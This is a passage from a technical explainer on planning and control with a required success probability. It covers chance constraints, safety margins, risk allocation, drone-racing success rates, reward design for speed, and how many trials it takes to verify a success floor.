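Here $P^{*}$ is the highest achievable probability of success, $U_L$ is the average utility of successful runs under the safest policy, and $U_E$ is the highest such average under any policy. If $U_E$ is hard to calculate, the planner can substitute the highest utility any single successful run can have, which is never lower. The proof compares the safest policy with a hypothetical one that succeeds slightly less often than the floor requires and has the highest possible utility when it succeeds. If the bonus makes the safest policy better than this hypothetical one, no policy below the floor can be optimal.

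Since such an ideal competitor may not exist, the formula can give a much larger bonus than necessary. Suppose that the utility at the fork is $0.9^{C}$, which makes the minimum utility 0. The safe route then has a utility of about 0.12, and a successful shortcut has 0.59. For a floor of 0.95, the formula gives a bonus of about 8.8, although the agent already prefers the safe route once the bonus exceeds 1.75. Either bonus produces a success probability of 1, because a bonus, like a failure penalty, can't make the quarter-share mixture the only best policy. The formula's bonus guarantees the floor and lets the designer use standard unconstrained algorithms, but the resulting policy may be slower than the floor requires.

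In *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026) tested a formula of this kind on two benchmarks, Aircraft Routing and Exploding Blocksworld. They describe the method as a tractable approximation to minimising success-only cost under a floor. They report that its expected costs were significantly lower than those of i-dual, which they use as a safety-first planner, and that it avoided the bias towards failure they find in the chance-constrained method.

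### Tests on Tireworld and River

Roche and colleagues tested their exact method for success-only cost on 16 problems with at least 1,000 states each. Nine were versions of Triangle Tireworld, the flat-tyre benchmark. The other seven were River problems, in which an agent must reach the far corner of a grid crossed by a river. The banks and the bridge are safe. In the water, each move may also push the agent one row towards a waterfall, which is a dead end.

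They compared the method with two others. One finds the cheapest of the safest policies. The other solves the linear program for all-runs cost with a failure penalty. For the second, they tried penalties of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and kept whichever acceptable policy had the lowest success-only cost. Each problem had 20 evenly spaced floors. The table gives the reduction in success-only cost relative to the safest policy, as an average over the floors and at its maximum, for seven of the problems:

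| Problem | Penalty planner, average (maximum) | Exact method, average (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Tireworld, 25 rows | 1% (7%) | 15% (47%) |
| Tireworld, 40 rows | 1% (4%) | 10% (29%) |
| Tireworld, 25 rows, fewer flat tyres | 4% (22%) | 23% (60%) |
| Tireworld, 25 rows, extra spares | 7% (15%) | 17% (40%) |
| River, 30 × 35 | 33% (33%) | 45% (60%) |
| River, 35 × 35, push probability 0.2 | 39% (40%) | 50% (61%) |
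| River, 35 × 35, push probability 0.4 | 0% (0%) | 23% (45%) |

The exact method's average saving ranged from 10 to 23% on Tireworld and from 23 to 50% on River, and its largest saving was 61%. It did better than the penalty planner on all 16 problems. On most River problems, the penalty planner's average and maximum savings were almost identical, which suggests that it used much the same route whatever the floor was.

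These savings are larger than an operator with a demanding floor should expect. Lowering the floor never excludes a policy, so the best success-only cost never rises, and the largest saving always occurs at the lowest floor tested. In the Tireworld problem with extra spares, the safest policy has a cost of 47.1. The exact method reduces this to 28.4 when the floor is 0.02, which is the maximum saving of 40%, but the car then fails in 98% of runs. The averages also give a floor near 0.1 as much weight as one near 0.9.

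There is stronger evidence that the floor controls the agent's behaviour. In the same problem, the exact method's success rate followed the floor, whereas a large failure penalty overrode the floor. Roche and colleagues found that their planner took shorter, riskier routes as the floor fell. The penalty planner kept roughly the same strategy, and the main change was in how many runs succeeded.

Roche and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may seem unfair, because neither of the other methods tries to minimise success-only cost, but reply that no existing planner does and that this is the right measure for some tasks. The results therefore show how much an operator who cares about success-only cost loses by optimising another measure, not that the other planners are poor at their own tasks. GUBS, which Roche and colleagues consider the closest existing criterion, also lets the agent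 consider the cost so far. Including it would have helped separate the benefit of that information from the benefit of the new objective.

The exact method solved every problem in under 5 seconds, while the penalty planner took up to 51. Adding elapsed cost to the state expanded the largest problem from 3,300 states to about 1.5 million. That number grows in proportion to the budget, so long tasks with finely measured costs could become too large. Roche and colleagues suggest a forward search that would examine only part of the enlarged model. The method also requires whole-number costs, and they leave continuous costs as an open problem.

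## Minimum-time control and the safety margin

The exact planners above work with separate states and whole-number costs, but a vehicle moves continuously, and its designer has to choose how hard it accelerates, how fast it goes and how close it passes to obstacles. *Minimum-time control* is the branch of control theory that deals with moving a system to a target as quickly as its physical limits allow. When nothing is uncertain, the quickest way usually takes the system right to some of those limits. To meet a success floor, the vehicle has to keep a safety margin, whose size depends on how large its errors are.

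### Full acceleration, then full braking

Consider a vehicle that must travel a distance d in a straight line, starting and ending at rest, and can neither accelerate nor brake harder than a. If the trip takes time T, the speed after time t can be at most at, because the vehicle started from rest. It can also be at most a(T − t), or the vehicle could not stop in time. The distance travelled is the area under the speed curve, and the largest area within both limits is a triangle of base T and height aT/2. So d is at most aT²/4, which means

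$$
T \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{d/a} .
$$

The vehicle achieves this time only if it accelerates at the limit for the first half of the trip and brakes at the limit for the second half. Control theorists call this *bang-bang control* because the control jumps from one extreme to the other. With a distance of 100 m and a limit of 4 m/s², the trip takes 10 seconds, and the vehicle reaches 20 m/s at the halfway mark.

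This plan leaves no braking power in reserve. If the brakes deliver only 3.6 m/s², the vehicle passes the goal at 6.3 m/s and stops 5.6 m beyond it. If the brakes work perfectly but the vehicle switches to them a tenth of a second late, it overshoots by 4 m. A plan that never used more than 3.6 m/s² would take 10.5 seconds, so a 10% reserve adds about 5% to the time.

### Why the fastest path touches the obstacle

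Distances behave the same way as braking power. The shortest path around the end of a wall touches that end, since any path further out could be shortened. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a passenger who wants a small automated aircraft to fly from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, while avoiding a no-fly zone and a storm. The shortest path passes close to both, so a tiny disturbance may push the aircraft into one of them.

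If the vehicle is equally likely to drift to either side of its planned path, a path that touches an obstacle fails about half the time. A path that touches two obstacles, with independent errors at each, succeeds about a quarter of the time. The required probability of success is usually higher than that, so the planned path has to stay some distance from each obstacle, called the *safety margin*, to allow for error.

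The safety margin may lengthen the path very little. Suppose the start and goal are 100 m apart, and a wall halfway between them extends 10 m past the straight line joining them. The shortest path, which touches the end of the wall, is 101.98 m long. A path that clears the wall by 1 m is only 0.41 m longer. If the vehicle's sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, this margin cuts the failure rate from 50% to 2.3%.

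Like the agent at the fork, a vehicle that minimises its path length with a required success probability of at least 0.95 fails as often as the requirement allows. It needs a margin of only 0.82 m, so it doesn't keep the full metre. The smaller margin shortens its path by less than 8 cm and makes it fail more than twice as often.

### From a chance constraint to a distance

A chance constraint on hitting an obstacle becomes a distance once the distribution of the error is known. Let m be the margin and σ the standard deviation of the error towards the obstacle. If the error is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the normal bell curve, the probability of failure is at most δ when

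$$
m \;\ge\; \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta) ,
$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$ is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian error exceeds with probability δ. This number is 1.645 for a permitted failure of 5%, 2.326 for 1% and 3.090 for 0.1%. The aircraft passenger accepts a risk of only 0.001%, which requires 4.265. At 50% the margin is zero, and above 50% it is negative, so the planned path could run through the obstacle. Planners that use this formula commonly assume a permitted failure of at most 50%.

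The margin grows slowly as the requirement tightens. Reducing failures from 1% to 0.1% takes only a third more distance, but that figure depends on the bell curve being accurate far out in its tail, where designers have the least data.

The same formula determines how much braking power to hold in reserve. A vehicle with feedback follows a planned path and corrects its errors as it goes, which uses some of the available thrust. If the plan already uses the maximum thrust, the vehicle has none left for corrections in that direction. Ono and colleagues therefore apply chance constraints to the thrust limit as well as to obstacles. Suppose the corrections in the 100 m trip have a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². To keep the chance of exceeding the limit at any given moment to 1%, the plan may use at most 4 − 2.326 × 0.2 = 3.53 m/s². The trip then takes 10.6 seconds instead of 10.

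### How the margin limits speed

So far the error has been the same at every speed. In practice it often grows with speed, because a delay in sensing or steering shifts the vehicle further when it is moving faster. A timing error with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds shifts it by 0.05 m for each metre per second of speed. If v is the speed, then σ = 0.05v. With 1 m of clearance on one side, the vehicle meets the constraint when

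$$
v \;\le\; \frac{1}{0.05\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)} .
$$

| Permitted failure | Margin in standard deviations | Top speed | Time to cover 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 12.2 m/s | 8.2 s |
| 1% | 2.326 | 8.6 m/s | 11.6 s |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 6.5 m/s | 15.5 s |

Reducing the failure probability from 5% to 1% adds about 0.85 seconds per percentage point to the time needed to reach the goal, while reducing it from 1% to 0.1% adds more than 4 seconds per point. If there were a wall 1 m away on each side, a permitted failure probability of 5% would leave only 2.5% for each wall, and the top speed would fall to 10.2 m/s.

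Driving slowly is not always safer, however, because a slower trip gives disturbances longer to act. In the model of Pilipovsky (2026), in *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming*, stretching the trip's duration also increases the total random disturbance, which grows with the square root of time. Suppose that gusts push the vehicle off course by a standard deviation of 0.05 m in the first second, that nothing corrects the drift, and that the 1 m gap lies at the end of the 100 m. The squared error at the gap is then

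$$
\sigma^2 \;=\; (0.05\,v)^2 + 0.05^2 \times \frac{100}{v} .
$$

At 10 m/s the vehicle fails in 2.8% of runs, mostly because of its speed. At 1 m/s it fails in 2.3%, mostly because it drifts for 100 seconds. The safest speed is about 3.7 m/s, with a failure rate just under 0.1%. Below that speed, going faster both shortens the trip and reduces the failure rate. A vehicle allowed to fail in 5% of runs would travel at 11.8 m/s, only slightly slower than it would without the gusts.

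*Continuous-Time Covariance Steering with Common Free-Final Time* (2026) has a related result for control problems where the finishing time is also optimised, although it minimises an accumulated cost rather than time alone. In an example with a finite best finishing time, stronger noise makes that time earlier, because uncertainty builds up faster and the controller has to act sooner. Feedback weakens this effect because, as Ono and colleagues point out, a suitable correction rule stops the spread around the planned path from growing continuously.

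### Dividing the permitted failure along the path

The margin formula covers one obstacle at one moment, but the required probability of success applies to the whole run. The planner therefore divides the permitted probability of failure among the places where the vehicle could hit something, as it would among the steps of a mission. This works because, by *Boole's inequality*, the chance that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances.

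Dividing the allowed risk into equal shares is simplest, but it wastes time. Ono and colleagues explain why with a racing car that must reach the finish as quickly as possible with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving closer to the wall shortens the path at a corner but not on a straight. A good driver therefore keeps a wide margin on the straights and takes nearly all the risk at the corners, where a narrow margin saves time. Ono and colleagues call this *risk allocation*.

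An example with two corners illustrates the gain. The error has a standard deviation of 1 m at both corners. Each metre of margin adds 1 second at the tight corner and 0.1 seconds at the gentle one, and the total allowed probability of failure is 5%.

| Division | Tight corner | Gentle corner | Time lost to margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.5%, margin 1.96 m | 2.5%, margin 1.96 m | 2.16 s |
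| Best shares | 4.7%, margin 1.67 m | 0.3%, margin 2.75 m | 1.95 s |

When the two corners have equal shares of the permitted failure probability, allowing more risk saves time at a rate of 0.17 seconds per percentage point at the tight corner but only 0.017 at the gentle one. The planner shifts risk to the tight corner until both rates are about 0.1 seconds per percentage point.

Such a division leaves some of the permitted failure rate unused when failures overlap. If no two failures can happen in the same run, the true failure rate equals the permitted one. If all N failures always happen together, the true rate is only 1/N of the permitted one, so a vehicle with ten constraints and a permitted rate of 5% would fail in 0.5% of runs. Ono and colleagues, who work out these two extremes, expect most practical problems to be near the first. For example, if the failures are independent and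 the permitted rate is 1%, the true rate is above 0.99%.

In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020) measured how much difference the division of risk makes. *Covariance steering* means choosing controls that shape both the average path and the spread of runs around it. In their simulation, a 300 kg spacecraft approaches and docks with another in orbit, in 15 steps of 4 seconds. It must stay within the other craft's line of sight throughout, with at most a 3% chance of failure.

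Their method starts with equal shares of the risk, finds the best controller for them, and calculates the true risk at each step and boundary. Where the true risk is lower than the share, the method takes back part of the difference. It then divides the recovered risk among the constraints that have used their full share, and repeats the process with the new shares until the objective stops improving.

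| Method | True probability of failure (3% permitted) |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.23% |
| Optimised shares | 2.998% |
| Replanning controller with covariance steering, equal shares | 1.13% |
| Earlier replanning controller, equal shares | 0.11% |

Optimising the shares raised the probability of failure to almost exactly the permitted level, nearly two and a half times the rate with equal shares. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras count this as an improvement, because the result is closer to the designer's specification. But they report only a slight decrease in the quantity being minimised, which combined thrust with distance from the target. The manoeuvre had a fixed duration, so the extra risk could not make the spacecraft arrive sooner, and an operator might well have preferred equal shares.

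The published set-up also seems to contain an error. The spacecraft starts 120 m from the target along one axis and can accelerate at no more than 0.1 m/s² along that axis. Even with full acceleration followed by full braking, covering that distance from rest to rest takes at least 69 seconds, but the manoeuvre lasts 60. Orbital forces are too weak to make up the difference. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the two ways of dividing risk than about a real docking.

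Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control via Path Integral and Finite Difference Methods*, object to using bounds such as Boole's inequality, because overestimating the risk can make a vehicle too cautious or lead the planner to conclude that no acceptable plan exists when one does. They instead end each run when the vehicle first leaves the safe region and add a fixed penalty for leaving, so each run counts as at most one failure. The designer has to adjust the penalty until the failure rate meets the requirement.

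### A controller that minimises expected time

Most of these studies minimise thrust or a mixture of objectives. Anderson, Byl and Hespanha (2025), in *Experiment Design with Gaussian Process Regression with Applications to Chance-Constrained Control*, minimise expected time under a chance constraint, but only for a very simple simulated vehicle. The vehicle starts at position 0 and has to stop between 1 and 1.05, and going beyond 1.05 counts as a crash. The control input is between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step, the random error per step has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a run lasts at most 15 steps. The constraint allows a 25% probability of failure, far more than a real vehicle's operator would accept.

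For most of the way, an input of 0.1 moves the vehicle by 0.1. From about 0.75 onwards, the same input moves it four times as far, which is eight times the width of the target. A vehicle that kept using full input would therefore probably jump over the target.

The clock stops at a crash as well as at an arrival, so Anderson and colleagues enforce the limit with a penalty for each crash, which is the reliability penalty described earlier. The constraint formally limits the expected number of crashes, which equals the probability of a crash because the first crash ends the run.

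When the vehicle's response is fully known, the best policy uses the maximum input until position 0.6, then gradually reduces it to zero near the target. As in the 100 m trip, the input stays at its limit while the vehicle is far from danger, but here the controller reduces it near the target because a small error there could cause a crash.

Anderson and colleagues were mainly interested in a controller that has to learn the vehicle's response from trial runs. They gave it data from up to 40 random trials and allowed one more before the timed run. Their method chooses the extra trial that should most improve the final controller. They compared it with three alternatives: another random trial, a trial of the best control sequence according to the existing data, and a trial of the best policy according to that data. A policy reacts to the vehicle's position. For each method they examined 1,000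 possible outcomes of the extra trial.

The chosen trial produced controllers that met the 25% limit more often than any alternative, except with ten earlier trials, when the policy that reacts to position did better. With larger sets of data, almost all of its controllers met the limit, and their expected time was clearly lower. In an example with 25 earlier trials, the controller's inputs never exceeded those of the fully informed policy, while the alternatives' inputs did in places, which made them riskier. When data were scarce, controllers tended to use all 15 steps because it was uncertain whether faster control would meet the limit.

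### Time and fuel in spacecraft design

Spacecraft designers use chance constraints, but they usually minimise fuel. In *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty*, Oguri and Lantoine (2026) plan a mission to the dwarf planet Ceres that passes Mars on the way. They limit the risk of violating the mission's constraints and minimise ΔV99, the total change in velocity that 99% of runs do not exceed. ΔV99 is a standard measure of how much fuel to carry, and it has the same form as the deadline criterion at p = 0.99, with fuel in place of time.

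According to Oguri and Lantoine, mission designers have traditionally handled such risks with rules of thumb, adding margins to the constraints and scheduling coasting periods, when the engine stays off. Coasting lengthens the trip, but if something goes wrong, the spacecraft can thrust during these periods to catch up. A trajectory that uses full thrust throughout has no such periods.

Other work from 2026 replaces these rules with explicit probabilities. *MASTO* (2026), which plans for missed engine firings, also minimises ΔV99. It limits the probabilities of needing more thrust than the engine can deliver and of entering a forbidden zone. *Robust Spacecraft Low-Thrust Trajectory Design* (2026) treats the spacecraft's mass as uncertain because it depends on how much fuel the corrections have used. Keeping the standard deviation of the final mass within 40 kg required higher planned thrust,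 which leaves less thrust in reserve for corrections.

Pilipovsky's 2026 method minimises the finishing time. It sets one allowed failure probability for the vehicle's position and speed and another for its control inputs, each covering the whole trip. It also requires the runs to end with a specified average and spread, so the vehicle can't save time by arriving with a wider spread. The method adjusts the length of each time interval separately while it designs the controls. Pilipovsky believes this is the first such method for vehicles with nonlinear dynamics and random disturbances.

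The objective is travel time plus a small term for the average path and the spread. Pilipovsky tested the method on a simulated vehicle with drag, whose disturbances depend on its speed, and reports that it predicts the spread more accurately than methods that hold the disturbances fixed at a reference path. This accuracy matters in minimum-time control because underestimating the spread makes the safety margin too small.

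## Success rates of fast drones in simulation and in flight

Drone racing is a practical test of minimum-time control, because a drone that flies a course faster has less time to correct an error before the next gate. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe the system that a team from Delft University of Technology used to win an autonomous drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and to beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. They flew the same course with controllers of different speeds and counted how often each one finished.

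### Six controllers on one course

The drones had to fly two laps through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 m wide, using only a camera and motion sensors on board. Each controller is a small neural network that converts the drone's estimated position, speed and orientation into motor commands 500 times a second. The team trained the networks by reinforcement learning in a simulator and named each one after the time of its fastest real flight, which for M16 was just over 16 seconds. They ran each network 100 times in the simulator while varying the drone's physical properties by up to 30%.

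| Controller | Simulated success | Mean simulated time | Real flights completed | Real success | Mean real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | 94% | 17.60 s | 1 of 4 | 25% | 16.56 s |
| M17 | 86% | 18.00 s | 5 of 7 | 71% | 17.28 s |
| M18 | 86% | 20.11 s | 8 of 12 | 67% | 18.76 s |
| M19 | 100% | 20.17 s | 5 of 7 | 71% | 19.56 s |
| M22 | 98% | 22.16 s | 7 of 9 | 78% | 22.03 s |
| M23 | 100% | 23.79 s | 38 of 43 | 88% | 23.69 s |

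The mean times cover completed runs only. M23 took 43% longer than M16 but finished far more often. The simulator predicted the real times to within 1.4 seconds, but it predicted success rates poorly. A designer who trusted the simulator and required a success probability of 0.90 would have chosen M16, which was the fastest and finished 94% of its simulated runs but only one in four of its real flights. A designer who required 0.95 would have chosen M19, which never failed in simulation but failed in two of its seven real flights. Bahnam and colleagues explain that the simulator doesn't accurately model errors in the position estimated from camera images, and that these errors sometimes caused real crashes.

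Most of these controllers flew too few times to estimate their success rates reliably. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 1% to 81% for M16 and 75% to 96% for M23. If the two were equally reliable, M16 would have at least three of their eight combined failures by chance about 1.3% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but there are too few flights to rank the four controllers in between.

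Hardware faults caused some of the crashes. Both of M17's crashes happened because hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer beyond its 16 g limit. M17 finished two of four flights before the team corrected for this and all three afterwards. On other flights, a camera cable bent under high thrust and picked up interference, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images and contributed to two crashes. Hard acceleration triggered these faults, so leaving the resulting crashes out of the count would make fast flight look safer than it was on those drones.

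The slower controllers may also have flown under worse conditions. After a crash or repair, the team flew one of its safer networks to recalibrate the camera, so M23 probably flew with a badly aligned camera more often than M16 did. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of M23's failures to hardware or development work.

The controllers differ in training as well as speed. The team retrained M16 from M17 and M22 from M23, with different starting positions, rewards and amounts of random variation. For the two slowest networks, it stopped rewarding progress above 10 m/s but did not penalize higher speeds, and both still averaged over 14 m/s in flight.

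None of the six networks was trained with an explicit minimum success rate. In training, each network earned points for progress or for passing gates and lost points for crashes and for letting the next gate leave the camera's view. All except M16 also lost points for fast rotation. Every network lost 10 points for a crash. M17 earned 10 points for passing a gate and M16 earned 30, so M16's crash penalty was only a third of its reward for a gate. A crash also ended the training run, so the network could not earn points from later gates. Like a failure penalty, these weights determined the success rate indirectly, and the team had to try several combinations to see how fast and reliable each made the drone. One early network switched the motors almost entirely between minimum and maximum, much like bang-bang control, and overheated them. The team then added a penalty for abrupt changes in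 the motor commands.

The competition format also encouraged risk. In the main event each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest time counted, so a team lost time and had to make repairs after a failed attempt, but lost no points. If the measured success rates were exact and attempts were independent, M23 would need two attempts, M17 three and M16 eleven for a 95% chance of finishing at least once. The knockout heats against human pilots did not allow repeated attempts, but the Delft team still used M17 in the first heat and M16 in the next two. M16 won its semi-final in 16.59 seconds by the organisers' clock. The team also won the final, but the published results give no finishing time for either drone.

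### Racing against opponents

An earlier drone, Swift, was the first autonomous system to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced it over three laps of a 75 m course with seven gates. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human time.

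Swift lost ten of its 25 races. Four losses followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and only two happened because Swift was slower. This suggests that a slightly slower and safer controller might have won more often. But it would also have lost some of the races that Swift won on speed, so we can't tell from these results whether it would have won more races overall.

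Human pilots adjust their risk during a race. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a pilot with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the chance of a crash. Swift has no information about its opponent and always aims for the fastest expected finish, so it may risk too much when ahead and too little when behind.

A more recent experiment comes close to combining speed with fewer collisions. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares controllers trained alone for the fastest lap with controllers trained by *league play*, in which a controller races against earlier versions of itself and a varied set of others. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the controllers trained alone averaged 4.93 seconds per lap and the league-trained ones 4.96. In a separate test, each controller raced copies of itself in races of up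 to eight drones. The average crash rate was 78% for the controllers trained alone and 23% for the league-trained ones.

League play therefore made laps 0.6% slower but greatly reduced crashes. Much of the improvement comes from letting drones detect each other. Controllers trained alone cannot do this, so four copies of one choose the same line and collide at the first gate 85% of the time. A drone that can see its rivals can often avoid them without slowing down much, but Geles and colleagues found that a smaller penalty for flying close to an opponent still made the drones faster and more likely to crash. The controllers trained alone also took the largest share of first places, despite failing to finish most of their races, so a designer who cared only about winning might still choose them.

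In real flights, the league-trained controller completed all 13 of its solo trials. When four such drones raced each other, they passed 90.87% of the gates on average. In these races, twelve drones missed 23 of 252 gates. Each drone had 21 gates to pass, so at least two did not finish, and the success rate, measured as the share of drones that finished, was at most 83%. These drones received their positions from external motion-capture cameras, so they avoided the estimation errors behind some of the Delft crashes.

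Schaepper, the human pilot, completed all ten solo trials, but when he raced a single autonomous drone, he completed only 53% of the course on average. He usually trailed and took more risk to catch up, as an agent does when it is running out of time to meet a deadline.

### A reward of minus one per step

The simplest reward for speed is minus one for every step until the agent reaches the goal, but none of these racing teams used it. If a run ends only at the goal, the total reward is minus the number of steps, so maximising the expected total minimises the expected time. This is the classical stochastic shortest path problem written as a reward.

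If a crash also ends the run and carries no penalty, the agent minimises its time over all runs, including failed ones, so its best policy is to crash early. At −1 point per step and the Delft simulator's 100 steps per second, a 16.56-second flight would score −1,656, while a crash after half a second would score −50. The crash would need a penalty of more than 1,606 points to score worse than the flight.

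Training methods usually also discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a run that never ends scores −1 / (1 − γ) = −100. If the designer sets the crash penalty to the same 100 points, every failed run scores −100 no matter when it fails, which removes the reward for failing early. The average score is then

$$
-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\Big(1-\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}}\big]\Big) ,
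$$

where N is the number of steps and the indicator is 1 if the run reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Maximising this is the same as giving a success after N steps a value of $\gamma^N$ and a failure a value of zero.

The discount factor now determines how much probability of success the agent will give up for speed. At the fork with γ = 0.99, the safe route is worth $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82, and the shortcut is worth 0.8 × $0.99^5$, or about 0.76, so the agent takes the safe route. With γ = 0.98 and a crash penalty of 50, the values are 0.67 and 0.72, and the agent always takes the shortcut. A designer who changes the discount factor to make training more stable may therefore change the success rate from 1 to 0.8.

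Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested the minus-one reward on tasks that restart after a failed attempt. In one task, a simulated two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target and stop there. If the arm runs out of time, it moves to a new starting position, but the target stays the same and the step count continues, with a penalty added. Three timeouts of 100 steps with a penalty of 20 each, then a success in 25 steps, give a score of −385. The agent can't improve its score by giving up, because only reaching the target stops the count.

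They compared this minus-one reward with a guiding reward that grows as the tip approaches the target, and with one that gives a point for each step spent on the target. The agents with the guiding reward learned fastest. Those with the minus-one reward learned more slowly and less evenly, but after training they reached the target about three times faster on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard version. These averages come from 30 trained agents per reward. The minus-one agents also stayed on the target longer, and on the hard version they scored higher on the guiding reward than the agents trained with it.

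The main difficulty is that an agent can't learn which actions are better until it reaches the goal. From their simulations, Vasan and colleagues estimate that learning succeeds if the untrained agent reaches the goal by chance at least ten times in 20,000 steps. Lengthening or shortening the time limit can make these chance successes more frequent. With suitable time limits, four kinds of real robot learned to reach targets from camera images within two to three hours. An untrained drone would almost never pass through 11 gates by chance, which probably explains why racing teams reward progress towards the next gate instead.

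### Requiring the goal instead of rewarding it

Another way to train an agent is to require that it reach the goal and minimise cost among the policies that do. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) does this by adding to the state the remaining budget and a record of whether the agent has entered an unsafe region. It trains one policy for a range of starting budgets, then searches for the smallest budget with which the agent still reaches the goal safely.

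In simulation, the new method reached the goal about as often as the best alternatives and cut cumulative cost by up to 57%. A standard method was also trained with many combinations of weights for progress, safety and cost, to check whether badly chosen weights explained the difference. No combination matched the new method. The paper also proves, for a small example, that no choice of weights gives the best policy.

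The costs in these tests mostly represent energy, so the lowest-cost policy is not always the fastest. A pendulum swings back and forth to build up momentum, which takes longer but uses less energy. A drone in a wind field also incurs a cost for every moment in the air, and its lowest-cost path, which first goes downwind, is also faster. The theory assumes that the outcome of every action is certain. A policy therefore either reaches the goal or doesn't, and finding the smallest sufficient budget is the same as applying the deadline criterion with cost in place of time and no failure allowed.

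*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to uncertain outcomes and a required success probability p. Training reduces cost where the agent's estimated chance of success is at least p, and raises the chance of success elsewhere. Discounting makes long tasks look less likely to succeed than they are. With γ = 0.99, the safe route at the fork would appear to succeed 82% of the time and would fall below a required 0.95. Pan and colleagues therefore divide the estimate by the average of $\gamma^N$ over successful runs. The corrected figure is not a guaranteed lower bound, so the method doesn't certify that the trained agent meets p.

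With the required probability of success, p, set to 0.5, Pan and colleagues' agents achieved success rates of 78% to 94% on four simulated tasks. An exact planner would have accepted more failures, up to the permitted 50%, if doing so lowered the cost. The training method prevents this by removing the conflicting part of each update when a change that lowers cost would also lower the chance of success. Pan and colleagues report that the success rate typically ends up above p as a result.

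A simulated hopping robot, whose movements included 10% random noise, was also tested at different values of p. At p = 0 it barely moved, since standing still is the lowest-cost way to fail. Between 0.1 and 0.7 it often reached the goal, at moderate cost. From 0.8 to 1 the cost rose sharply and the success rate hardly improved. The setting p influences the success rate but doesn't determine it, so a designer still has to measure how often the trained agent succeeds.

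### Why the fastest controller that passes may be a lucky one

A designer with several controllers could test each one, reject those whose measured success rate is below the floor and choose the fastest of the rest. This procedure favours controllers whose success rates the tests overestimate. Suppose that 100 controllers all have a true success probability of 0.90, that the floor is 0.95 and that each gets 20 trials. A controller passes if it fails at most once, which happens with probability

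$$
0.9^{20} + 20\times 0.1\times 0.9^{19} \;\approx\; 0.39 .
$$

About 39 controllers pass, although none of them has the required probability of success. Their measured success rates average 96.6%. With 100 trials each, about six would still pass.

Choosing by speed makes the error worse if faster controllers are less reliable. Suppose ten fast controllers have a true success probability of 0.85 and ten slower ones have 0.97. Each fast controller has only an 18% chance of passing a 20-trial test, but there is an 85% chance that at least one of the ten passes. When one does, the designer chooses it over all the slower ones, even though most of those also pass and do meet the required success probability. Adding more fast candidates makes this mistake more likely.

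Training in a simulator involves the same kind of selection on a much larger scale. The algorithm repeatedly changes a network to raise its simulated reward, and some changes help only because the simulator is wrong. For example, if the simulator leaves out camera errors, training doesn't reward the network for keeping a margin for them. Varying the drone's physical properties at random limits the problem, because the network has to do well on many slightly different drones. However, this covers only the properties that the designer thought to vary.

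### How many trials a success floor requires

A test without any failures is the quickest way to show that a controller meets a floor. If its true success probability is p, it succeeds n times in a row with probability $p^n$. For 95% confidence, a controller at or below the floor must have at most a 5% chance of passing, so

$$
n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p} .
$$

This gives 29 trials for a floor of 0.90, 59 for 0.95, 299 for 0.99 and 2,995 for 0.999. M23, the most tested of the Delft controllers, made 43 flights. Even if all had succeeded, they would have supported a floor of only 0.93. At M23's average pace, 59 flights would take 23 minutes in the air and 299 would take about two hours, not counting battery changes and repairs.

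Simulated trials are far easier to run than real flights, but they can establish a success rate only for the simulator. M23 had no failures in 100 simulated runs, which supports a simulated success rate of at least 97%, but it finished only 88% of its real flights.

Good controllers often fail a test that allows no failures. Permitting one or two failures in a longer test gives them a better chance without making the test easier for a controller exactly at the floor:

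| Trials | Failures allowed | Passes if true success is 95% | Passes if true success is 99% | Passes if true success is 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% | 94% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% | 99.6% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 87% | over 99.9% |

### Correcting for selection

The simplest remedy is to choose a controller from the first set of trials and then test it again, ignoring the earlier results. In the example with ten fast and ten slower controllers, a fast one has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of passing a new test of 59 trials. But a slower one, which meets the floor, has only a 17% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 600 trials.

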